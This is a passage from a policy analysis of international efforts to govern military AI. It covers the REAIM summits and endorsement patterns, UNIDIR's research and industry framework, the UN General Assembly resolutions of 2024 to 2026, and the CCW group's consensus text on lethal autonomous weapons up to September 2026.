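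The summa documents became more specific over time, for example on accountability. At Seoul, governments had encouraged accountability frameworks in general terms. Pathways to Action recommends audit trails, incident reports, clear chains of command and procedures for investigating what went wrong, including digital forensics. If a strike hit the wrong building, such records could help investigators establish what the software had recommended, who accepted the recommendation and whether that person had the right training. The document also suggests that each government appoint a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", so that foreign officials know whom to call.

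Its recommendations on testing resemble those in the American declaration. It also recommends that armed forces assess legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update those assessments when the system or its surroundings change. Software that helps commanders make decisions, including targeting software such as Lavender, should support human judgement without replacing it. How closely people need to be involved depends on factors such as their training and how tired they are.

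The international recommendations would be familiar to any arms control official. Governments could exchange their methods for legal reviews, hold joint exercises, visit one another's facilities and set up channels for communicating in a crisis. All of these measures are voluntary, and governments would share information only where national security allowed.

The text mentions frontier AI once, where it warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for testing it and refers to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. It recommends research on making AI systems more robust and easier to interpret, but proposes no limits on the most capable models.

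Pathways to Action is more specific than the earlier documents but no more binding. Its recommendations follow the words "we invite", which is weaker wording than the promise to implement in the American declaration. They are meant for companies and universities as well as governments. The document contains no request for progress reports, and nobody will check whether the recommendations are carried out.

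### The Global Commission

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first summit. Its commissioners and supporting experts were to advise governments independently. HCSS provides the commission's secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry. The commission held its third meeting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in November 2024, working with a South African defence AI research unit, according to HCSS's *Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

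The commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, came out in September 2025, and five commissioners presented it in A Coruña. The title refers to considering law and safety from the first planning stage, rather than checking for problems once a system is finished. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, the commission favoured, among other ideas, databases of the possible risks and side effects of military AI systems.

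Governments noted the report in Pathways to Action. HCSS cites this as proof of the commission's direct contribution, though as the secretariat it has an interest in saying so. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, compared the two texts and found that governments had taken up the commission's three guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations. They accepted that military AI should rest on law and ethics, and that national policies should keep people responsible throughout a system's life. They left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

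The first two omissions are probably due to the cost of new institutions. To explain the third, RSIS argues that nuclear-armed states reject any conditions on their arsenals. That may explain why they would oppose a binding agreement, but it doesn't explain why the 2026 document also lacks the voluntary commitment made in Seoul, even though the United States had endorsed the Seoul text and Britain had co-hosted that summit.

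### How many governments endorsed each text

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing governments | Over 50 to over 60, depending on the count | About 60 or slightly more | 35 at the summit, 45 later |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

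Governments can endorse a text after a summit ends, so endorsement totals depend on the date. On the final day in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the document, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February. *A Coruña Declaration*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45.

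The number of endorsing governments appears to have fallen by more than 40% from the Seoul total if the first-day figure is used, but by about a quarter with the later figure. Attendance also fell, from 96 countries to 85. The number of endorsing governments was equivalent to a little over 60% of those attending in Seoul and, using the later figure, just over half in A Coruña.

According to both RSIS and Just Security, the United States endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint, while China endorsed only the Call to Action. The A Coruña document was the first that neither country endorsed.

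The 45 include 31 European states, counting Turkey and the countries of the South Caucasus as European. Four are African, three are Latin American and five are Asian. Norway, the Philippines and Pakistan are among them, although none had joined the American declaration when its list of supporters came out in 2023. Pakistan's endorsement is the most interesting because it has nuclear weapons and its rival India did not endorse.

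### Why support fell

According to Just Security, no government has officially explained its decision, so explanations rest on delegates' remarks and inference. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that Washington might annex Greenland, and disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

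Spain's list partly supports this explanation. It omits Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia and depend heavily on American protection. They may not have wanted to endorse a military document that the United States had turned down. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed it, as did 22 of the EU's 27 members. The transatlantic quarrel explains even less outside Europe. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, met her counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, Mauritania and North Macedonia at the summit, and only Kenya appears on the list.

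American policy best explains the American absence. The Trump administration had already voted against a UN resolution on military AI, and it wanted the armed forces to adopt the technology faster. The content of Pathways to Action was probably not the main obstacle, since the previous administration had promoted many of the same measures. According to Just Security, Washington has rejected REAIM less firmly than a UN role in governing AI. American policy does not explain China's absence, since China had declined to endorse the Seoul text when the United States still supported the process.

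Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even though the document was not binding. Just Security also wrote that the absences were hard to separate from the more prescriptive text. A foreign ministry can support a general appeal on its own authority, but it has to ask the defence ministry whether audit trails and a national AI officer are feasible before endorsing them. The time this takes would also help explain why ten governments joined only after the summit. For the smaller countries, this seems more convincing than any explanation involving Greenland.

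Rivalry adds to governments' reluctance to commit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They might all be safer with restrictions, but each fears being the only one to observe them. A precise commitment makes that fear worse because a country can see more clearly what it would be giving up. Brekelmans's answer was to develop military AI quickly while continuing to work on its responsible use.

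Fatigue may also have contributed. Spain had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks the process lost momentum because of the delay. Some observers also blame the parallel discussions at the UN. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored those UN resolutions and meant them to complement the summits. Even so, a foreign ministry with a handful of disarmament staff may see little point in endorsing a third REAIM document while the UN is discussing the same subject. Governments were still interested in the meetings themselves, since 85 countries came to A Coruña.

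### The Nairobi summit

The A Coruña summit ended without a next host. In June 2026, Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, announced in Geneva that Nairobi would hold the fourth summit. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that he spoke on behalf of the defence minister and promised a focus on practical implementation, including help for countries that need to build expertise. The summit was originally set for 7 and 8 April 2027, but by late October *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, gave the dates as 14 and 15 April.

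Kenya knows the process well, having co-hosted the Seoul summit and convened the African consultations in 2024 and 2025 (Harjani, 2026, *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*). Harjani thinks Kenya should stop treating another document as the main goal. He suggests working groups that write guidelines on specific problems, an idea he takes from the stalled American declaration, along with a permanent forum for companies and more training through regional organisations. The working groups look the most useful, because three documents already cover the principles and a defence ministry that wants to test a targeting program needs instructions more than another document on principles.

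Other analysts ask whether the summits should remain separate from the UN. Just Security reports that most governments in Geneva in June 2026 wanted a universal UN process on military AI, and suggests that REAIM could be useful by giving developing countries better access to the companies that build the technology. But UNIDIR has since announced its own forum to bring governments and industry together, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), so REAIM may not be the only forum in that role.

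Harjani still sees a reason for the summits to continue. When he wrote in July, the UN discussions had not identified specific points of agreement among governments, but each summit had produced a text that dozens of them could support. He thinks a smaller, more technical meeting is better suited to questions such as how to test military AI or how it affects commanders' decisions. Spain wanted both the summits and the UN discussions, and its officials in A Coruña called for the UN to take up the summit's conclusions.

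## UNIDIR and the General Assembly take up military AI, 2013 to 2026

The UN's disarmament bodies were already working on military AI when Spanish officials in A Coruña called for the UN to take up their summit's conclusions. Researchers at UNIDIR, the disarmament research institute in Geneva, had followed autonomous weapons since the CCW talks began and had gradually moved on to other military uses of AI. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI as a whole in 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, sponsored it, and by October 2026 they had 171 votes in the First Committee for a "structured dialogue".

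### How UNIDIR works

The General Assembly founded UNIDIR in 1980. The institute belongs to the UN, but governments do not negotiate the wording of its papers as they do the reports of the autonomous weapons group. A UNIDIR researcher can therefore call a proposed definition muddled more easily than an official at the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), who has to serve the delegation that proposed it. This independence comes with an insecure income, because UNIDIR gets a small grant from the UN's regular budget and has to raise most of its money from governments and other donors.

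UNIDIR wrote its early work on autonomy for diplomats who had just been assigned the subject. In 2014 it began a series of papers called *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. The phrase "increasingly autonomous", though cumbersome, let the researchers discuss a trend without first deciding which weapons counted as autonomous, the question that later delayed Amandeep Singh Gill's group. One early paper examined the phrase "meaningful human control", and others dealt with ethics, accidents and the use of such weapons at sea.

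### Two studies of military AI

By 2020 the institute was examining ideas that applied to any military use of AI. Diplomats often demanded that such systems be predictable and understandable. In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel showed that "predictable" could mean that a system performs as consistently in the field as it did in tests, that people can anticipate its particular actions, or that they can foresee the effects of using it. The paper is an analysis with no experiments, but the distinction is useful to anyone drafting a rule. A drone might recognise armoured vehicles as reliably as its makers promised, yet its commander may still be unable to say which vehicle it will find first or how the enemy will react when it attacks. A government that promised only "predictable" weapons could cite the test results to claim it had kept its word.

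Holland Michel also argued that how well someone understands a machine depends on the person as well as the machine. An explanation that satisfies the engineer who built a targeting program may mean nothing to a tired officer with two minutes to decide.

In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas, another UNIDIR researcher, laid the groundwork for confidence-building measures by separating the risks within the technology from those it creates between countries. Within the technology, a system may fail in unfamiliar conditions, an enemy may tamper with it, or its users may misunderstand it or trust it too much. Between countries, AI may lead to miscalculation, escalation or the spread of dangerous capabilities. Sorting the risks helps negotiators see what a particular measure could achieve. For example, joint work on testing might reduce the number of malfunctions, while a hotline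 might stop a malfunction from turning into a war.

### Help for governments and delegations

Small foreign ministries can't do this kind of analysis themselves. UNIDIR offers papers, briefings and an orientation course for diplomats who are new to disarmament. It has also published draft guidelines for governments writing a national strategy on AI in defence. A government writing such a strategy must decide who in the ministry is responsible for AI, and its diplomats can then draw on more than general principles when they speak in Geneva.

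The institute has also worked closely with the REAIM summits. In its account of the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR (2026) reports that it advised the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish hosts in turn, starting well before the first summit, and contributed expertise to the Global Commission. It also designed and ran the 2025 regional consultations, which gave it access to officials and specialists from countries that rarely write papers for the CCW.

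UNIDIR turned the results into a report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, and launched it in A Coruña. The report combines existing national policies with what people told UNIDIR in each region. It covers the life of an AI system, from procurement to the response when something goes wrong, and how governments might manage a crisis between them. It also includes figures on which kinds of assurance buyers put first when purchasing different types of military AI. An official who needs a procurement rule can look up what other countries have done, which is more practical help than most diplomatic texts offer.

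The report ends with recommendations for the future of REAIM, a process the institute had helped to build by advising the hosts and running the consultations. That involvement doesn't make its conclusions wrong, and few other organisations knew the summits as well. But a government deciding whether to hold a fourth summit would have had reason to also seek a more detached opinion.

UNIDIR also brings together companies and academic institutions through its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE). Participants include a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing that runs an unofficial dialogue on AI and security with Brookings, the Washington think tank. The centre's researchers met UNIDIR's in A Coruña to compare experience of confidence-building measures. Such contacts let Chinese and American specialists test ideas before either government has to take a position on them.

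UNIDIR's conferences are larger and more public. The second Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics took place at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 18 and 19 June 2026. Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* lists diplomats, military representatives, researchers, companies and civil society among the intended participants. UNIDIR scheduled the conference for the two days after the governments' exchange on military AI, so delegates who had travelled to Geneva for the exchange could stay for it.

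### A framework for companies

In A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies. It is aimed at companies because a supplier chooses the training data, designs the operator's screen and decides how long to support the product, and many of those choices are hard to undo by the time a defence ministry reviews the system. The framework is also meant to give governments a clearer idea of what to ask of a contractor.

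Before the launch, the two UN bodies held a closed meeting with companies attending the summit. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation took part as collaborators on the framework. Participants discussed how customers might misuse the companies' products and where testing fell short. They could repeat what they heard but not who had said it. A company is more likely to admit to such problems in private, but outsiders can't tell which parts of the guidelines reflect the companies' advice. SIPRI's warning about undue industry influence applies here as much as to the summits.

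When the framework was "launched", most of the work on it remained to be done. UNIDIR was still looking for collaborators after the summit, and in October its director, Robin Geiss, described the framework as still under development. That week the institute was due to consult defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors, according to ABC News. The involvement of the human rights office was a departure from the CCW talks, which had largely left human rights law aside.

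### Donors and independence

UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the last day of the governments' exchange. It is meant to be a permanent centre for research, training and discussion among governments. Geiss told reporters in October that the five major nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, had all contributed money.

The United States and Russia had both voted against a UN resolution on military AI the year before, and the United States had not taken part in the June exchange. Geiss did not say how much each had given or on what terms, so the contributions are weak evidence of support for any particular UN process. They do suggest that governments which won't accept UN negotiations on military AI may still pay for UN research on it, since a study doesn't commit them to anything and donors can expect their own experts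 to be heard.

UNIDIR's dependence on donors limits it less visibly than censorship would. A government that dislikes a finding can decline to fund the next project, and a director who needs money from all five nuclear powers has reason to choose subjects they can all tolerate. On those terms, guidance on testing and procurement is much easier to fund than an investigation into whether a named country's use of targeting software was illegal. UNIDIR's published work, which emphasizes methods and voluntary guidelines, fits this pattern, though an institute meant to serve every UN member might have made the same choices with a guaranteed budget.

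Having many donors offers some protection, because no single government can close a programme by withdrawing its funding. This is also a reason to value the rival powers' money beyond the sums involved.

### What UNIDIR does about frontier AI

UNIDIR defines its subject as AI and international peace and security, which is broader than military AI. *UNIDIR transcends geopolitical barriers on AI and security*, its June 2026 account of its own work, mentions deepfakes and cyber operations alongside autonomous military systems. UNIDIR has also published a primer by Puscas on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and their implications for international security. So the institute has written about general-purpose models, but as a source of danger between countries.

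UNIDIR's new project on armed groups comes closest to the concerns of people who work on frontier AI. Geiss said such groups were already using AI to plan and carry out operations and to organise supplies. An ordinary commercial model can help with much of this, so they don't need a military system. UNIDIR can document the misuse and bring it to governments' attention, but neither it nor most of the diplomats who read its papers can make the company behind the model change anything.

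Elsewhere in the UN, civilian AI has a separate track, with an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue, as SIPRI notes.

### The first resolution, 2024

The General Assembly took up the wider subject through REAIM. The Dutch trade magazine Computable traced the 2024 resolution to the summit in The Hague and said the resolution aimed for international norms and guidelines on using military AI responsibly. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The United States, which was then still promoting its own political declaration, voted in favour.

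The resolution committed governments to very little. It affirmed the importance of international law and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI and write a report. The sponsors wanted those views to focus on uses other than autonomous weapons, which kept the new process from overlapping with the CCW's work. Most governments voted for the text, which they could do without saying whether they favoured a treaty.

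The sponsors had begun with a small request, as France did in the CCW in 2013, but in New York they could go ahead without Russia's consent.

### The Secretary-General's report

António Guterres published his report on AI in the military domain in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues point out in SIPRI's yearbook that it was the first by a Secretary-General on the subject. His staff drew on submissions from governments, civil society and others. The report covers the opportunities and challenges of military AI and sets out the rules and principles that governments or other bodies had already proposed.

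Such a report has modest uses. A delegation from a small country can learn from one document what its counterparts think, and a government that has put its position on paper will find it a little harder to claim later that it never considered the matter. But a submission does not bind the government that sends it. The report was a better guide to what governments were willing to say about military AI than to what their armies were doing with it, because foreign ministries tend to send in the policies they are proudest of, and a country that is using AI to pick targets in a war has little reason to describe how.

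### The American vote changes, 2025

The Netherlands and South Korea returned to the First Committee that autumn with a second text. In *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the committee, the Netherlands said that AI could protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands", and do the opposite in the wrong ones. Introducing the resolution, the Dutch delegate described a step-by-step approach with no fixed endpoint, according to a United Nations transcript. A core group of countries had worked on the draft, which had 63 co-sponsors.

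The new step in the text was three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva in 2026, where governments could discuss the Secretary-General's conclusions and what to do next. All UN members, observer states, international and regional organisations and the Red Cross could take part. Afterwards UNODA would write a "factual summary" for the First Committee, and delegations would not have to agree on a conclusion.

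The United States nevertheless voted no. Its delegation said the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Americans understood that the sponsors' step-by-step approach, with no fixed endpoint, could well turn a three-day conversation into standing talks and eventually lead to rules. A government that wanted neither had reason to object early, though it may have been wrong to suppose that its vote would slow the others down. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joining the United States in opposition.

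A resolution on nuclear weapons in the same session met much wider opposition. It demanded human control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear forces, including any that contain AI, until nuclear weapons are abolished. The Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it, although all but Russia had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not vote against it.

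The three Western powers evidently did not object to human control itself. They may have objected to the demand because it went further than their promise, covering whole communication systems as well as the decision to fire, and because it came in a text that looked forward to the elimination of their arsenals. They may also have disliked having the Assembly tell them to do what they had volunteered to do. The Dutch and South Korean approach of asking only for reports and meetings had kept the support of nearly 50 more governments.

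### Three days in Geneva, June 2026

The exchange ran from 15 to 17 June. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first UN meeting of governments and non-governmental organisations on military AI as a whole. Participants heard about the Maven Smart System, a program that helps to identify targets, which American forces had used in the air campaign against Iran earlier in the year. They also heard about decision-support systems that recommend a course of action to a commander.

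Many of those present worried about speed. If software proposes targets faster than before, officers have less time to consider each one and may miss errors that a slower process would have caught. Two armies working at this pace could also escalate a fight before either government has decided to. Some speakers extended the argument to nuclear command, and many insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

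They were much further apart on remedies. Some wanted a binding ban on using AI in targeting systems. Others preferred exchanging information, or a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly rejected anything binding. A ban on AI in targeting would cover programs such as Maven as well as autonomous weapons. Armies that already depended on such programs were never likely to accept a ban, and armies that did not yet have them may have seen it as a way to catch up.

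Not everyone accepted how governments had framed the subject. Chantal Joris of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, attended with two colleagues from Privacy International. They called their account *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026). The title recalls Christof Heyns's warning in 2013 that governments might also use such technology on their own populations. Software that searches phone records for fighters abroad can also search them for protesters at home, a use that a forum for disarmament experts is poorly placed to deal with.

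### Who wanted a standing process

By the end of the exchange, most of the governments present wanted the UN to set up something more permanent. Many wanted an open-ended working group, which any UN member may join and which meets over several years. Some supporters wanted to give the group a narrow task, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, because one covering all of military AI might never finish. The three largest military powers took different positions, according to Just Security.

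| | Vote in 2025 | June 2026 exchange | View of a new UN process |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Absent | Opposed to a UN role in governing AI |
| Russia | Against | Attended and submitted a paper | Acceptable if it works by consensus and includes all the major powers |
| China | In favour | Attended | In favour |

The United States objected on principle, arguing at the 2025 vote that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. It gave similar reasons in 2026 for keeping emerging technologies off the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament and adopt recommendations by consensus. As a result, the commission could meet only informally that year, to discuss its working methods.

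Russia then proposed the same commission as the place to discuss military AI. It praised the commission's universal membership and said the members could agree on practical guiding principles. Just Security suspects Russia was making trouble, since it knew that Washington had just prevented the commission from meeting properly. But Russia also had a serious reason to propose the commission, where it could block any text it disliked. It insisted that every major power take part, which gave the absent United States a second veto, over whether the talks could start.

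China supported a new process and used the occasion to accuse the United States of supervising its AI companies too loosely. With a large and modern army, China has its own reasons to be careful about limits on military AI. But supporting the process required little of China at this stage, because nobody had yet proposed a limit that it would have had to accept or refuse.

The sponsors could have offered Russia and the United States a working group that decided by consensus. That might have brought in both, or at least Russia, but either could then have blocked any result. A group that voted could adopt recommendations without them, but these would be a poor guide to how the best-equipped armies were going to behave. Just Security favours a working group and leaves the voting rule open, observing that a process is universal if every state may join, even if some choose not to. That is a reasonable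 legal definition, but it offers less reassurance to anyone concerned mainly with how the absent states behave.

The timing was also awkward. The First Committee would vote in October, but the CCW's review conference, which had to decide the future of the autonomous weapons group, would not meet until 16 November. A working group created in October might duplicate the older talks or draw attention away from them, but if the sponsors waited for the review conference, they would lose a year. Delegations were also tired after recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the months before the session to consider possible next steps.

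### The October 2026 vote

The First Committee adopted the third Dutch and South Korean resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 votes in favour. The text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), published by the South Korean government's news service. That autumn, 163 states supported a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots.

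The name suggests a compromise. Governments that wanted regular talks got some of what they had asked for, since a dialogue can continue beyond a single three-day meeting and "structured" implies an agreed programme. But the term is softer than "working group", which in UN practice usually means a body that has to produce a report and try to agree on recommendations. The softer term also let the sponsors move ahead before the CCW had decided what to do about autonomous weapons. They had been able to add a step each year because each was small. At that pace, the UN had taken two years to get from asking governments for their views to planning a dialogue, and in that time American forces had gone to war with AI helping to choose their targets.

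UNIDIR's own forum on military AI was due to open on 22 October, though Geiss was vague about what it would do. It may give the governments' dialogue the technical help it will need, particularly from companies, which have no seat in the First Committee. It could also become another set of meetings for the same few diplomats. The institute had recognised this danger in February, when it called for "coherence" among the growing number of UN processes.

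## An agreed text on autonomous weapons but no treaty, 2020 to 2026

The General Assembly took up military AI in small annual steps. Meanwhile, the CCW's expert group in Geneva kept working on autonomous weapons under a rule that let any party stop it. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a detailed text by consensus. Eleven weeks later, the convention's review conference gave the group two more years to produce "an instrument", but governments could not agree that the instrument should be a treaty.

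### From the 2021 review conference to the 2023 mandate

The pandemic disrupted the group's meetings in 2020, and governments that wanted a treaty looked to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021. Review conferences take place about every five years and can set a new direction for the convention. Many delegations wanted this one to open negotiations on binding rules, but Russia, India and the United States did not, and any one of them could have blocked the decision. The parties instead told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). That wording could cover a treaty or just an exchange of good practice.

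The group made more progress than this mandate suggests. According to Digital Watch, the group concluded in 2023 that armed forces must not deploy autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law, and should limit the targets, duration and scope of operations for all others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach because it forbids some systems and regulates the rest.

Under the November 2023 mandate, the group had only to formulate "elements" of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". Opponents of a treaty could therefore work on the details without conceding that there should be one. France's delegate still relied on this wording in the last week of the talks, reminding colleagues that the text was "not a treaty", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Portugal's delegate argued that this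 gave everyone more room for compromise.

### How the chair used the rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, introduced his rolling text at the group's second session of 2024, using proposals governments had made at the first. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and he held many informal consultations in between. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, he says the text moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical questions.

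Governments gave him many papers to draw on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists papers from Brazil, India, Czechia and the United States, as well as a joint paper on the "human element" from 11 European countries. In January 2026 he also went through his latest changes with observers, including campaign groups, in an online meeting, according to Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026).

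The text was subject to the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could provisionally accept a sentence on accountability, then withdraw its agreement later if it disliked the definition. This made early concessions less risky, but it also let any of the 128 parties reopen any line in the final week.

As the text became more complete, more governments said they were ready to negotiate on it. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The same countries submitted their statement to the CCW's annual meeting that November. Delegations did not debate it because they had shortened the meeting and skipped the general debate, finishing in 31 minutes, according to Reaching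 Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken the same position. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership.

### What the December 2025 version contained

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five sections. The first describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology. Such a system can identify a target, choose it and attack it with no human operator stepping in. A system still counts if an operator has set the parameters for its targets, or if it damages objects without killing anyone. Delegates called this a "characterisation" rather than a definition, and kept the right to change it or exclude certain types of system later. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought the characterisation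 good enough for the current talks but wanted negotiators to drop the word "lethal" from any treaty.

The second section restates existing law. International humanitarian law applies whatever technology is used, and it imposes duties on states and people, not on machines. If no treaty covers a case, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants. Treaty drafters have used versions of this formula, known as the Martens clause, since 1899.

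The third section contains the two tiers. The first forbids using systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause needless suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law. It also forbids using a system if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Most of this is already illegal with any weapon, so the first tier adds few restrictions for an army that obeys the law.

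The second tier further requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it. Armed forces should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or it disables itself. An officer who released a weapon over a whole district for several days would therefore need to be able to anticipate what it might hit. The 2019 guiding principles had not specified how much a commander must foresee.

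The fourth section covers safeguards before and during a weapon's service. States should carry out legal reviews, test systems in realistic conditions, train operators, and reduce unintended bias and automation bias. They should review a system again if a change significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. Much of this resembles the American political declaration, but the section applies only to autonomous weapons.

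Under the final section, states must keep individuals accountable through a human chain of command. They also need a way to investigate incidents that may have broken the law, which leaves each government to investigate its own forces. States should also give operators displays and controls they can understand.

### What changed by September 2026

The largest deletion was a paragraph on production and trade, which In den Bosch removed on 3 September 2026. Under the December version, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" systems that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript, he said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He left the matter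 for possible future negotiations.

Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons reaching the wrong hands. They had good reason for concern, because a country with a large stockpile can quickly break a promise not to use it. Disarmament treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore ban production and stockpiles as well as use.

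The wording on the human role also changed. The November 2024 text had "human control and judgement", and the December 2025 version reversed the nouns. In September 2026 the Turkish delegate referred to "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. In that phrase "human" describes only the judgment, so a government could more easily argue that a limit built into the software counts as control. This suited the United States, which had long objected to "human control".

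The wording on legal reviews became firmer. In December they were listed under "should", but in her September statement the Turkish delegate treated them as something states "must" do. She added that each state would carry them out according to its own existing obligations. On that reading, "must" creates no new duty for countries outside the Additional Protocol that requires such reviews.

### Which systems the text covers

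During the final session UNIDIR ran four morning workshops in which delegates applied the law to realistic scenarios, according to UNODA. The table takes the same approach to help show what the characterisation covers, applying it to a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it dives onto a target), software that proposes targets and a general language model. The September column is based on the explanation that in den Bosch gave the group on the day it adopted its report.

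| System and use | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that hunts for any tank in a valley | Inside | Inside |
| The same munition, sent against a tank platoon that officers have identified | Probably inside | Arguably outside |
| Software that proposes targets to an officer, who decides whether to attack | Outside | Outside |
| Language model that summarises reports for a military staff | Outside | Outside |

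Suppose an officer programs the munition to search a valley for 40 minutes and hit any tank it recognises. The munition combines a warhead with sensors and software, and it chooses and attacks a tank without further help. It still falls within the category even though the officer set the place, time and type of target, and even though it attacks tanks rather than people.

Some munitions can attack on their own but also have a mode in which the operator approves each strike. The December version already classified systems by what they "can" do. In September, in den Bosch stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The paragraph therefore covers a munition with both modes, even if its maker advertises it as a remotely piloted weapon, but not one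 that cannot attack without approval.

The September text excludes from the category systems used against a "specific group of targets", which in den Bosch explained as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. He contrasted this with a class of targets from which the system chooses for itself, which does not take a system out of the category. The text therefore apparently excludes a weapon sent against a particular platoon, even if the weapon decides which tank to hit first.

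But the same munition could search for any tank on its next mission. The text covers it on both missions if the test is what it can do, but its status changes between missions if the test is how officers use it. In den Bosch wanted delegations to read the sentences together, and governments that buy these munitions have an obvious interest in the narrower reading.

Programs that propose targets, such as Lavender and Maven, fall outside the text even if the officer reviewing each proposal has only a few seconds and approves almost all of them. The text would probably cover a system that linked such a program to a gun and fired unless somebody objected in time. It would also cover a system that replaced the officer with a second program. Sari (2026) makes a related point about the American directive on autonomous weapons, which defines an operator as a person.

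The language model is even further from the category, since it isn't part of a weapon and doesn't attack anything. September's emphasis on capability does not change that. According to the United Nations, a Nigerian delegate described the paragraph as focusing on a system's capacity to identify, select and engage targets. A model that drafts summaries cannot engage targets. If an army built the same model into a drone to choose its targets, the drone would be an autonomous weapon and the model one of its components. The rules would then apply to the army's use of the drone, but the model's other uses would remain outside the talks.

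### The consensus report of 4 September

In den Bosch opened the last session on 31 August by reminding delegates of their task, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations transcript. By 3 September most of those who spoke on his revised draft could accept it. South Korea, Canada and France were ready to accept it unchanged. Switzerland saw a "possible landing zone" but regarded the draft as the minimum and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

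On Friday it was still uncertain whether there would be a report. Le Poidevin (2026) wrote for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' resistance had put agreement in doubt. In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting continue as if its deadline had not passed, and asked delegates to return at half past seven. They adopted the report by consensus that night.

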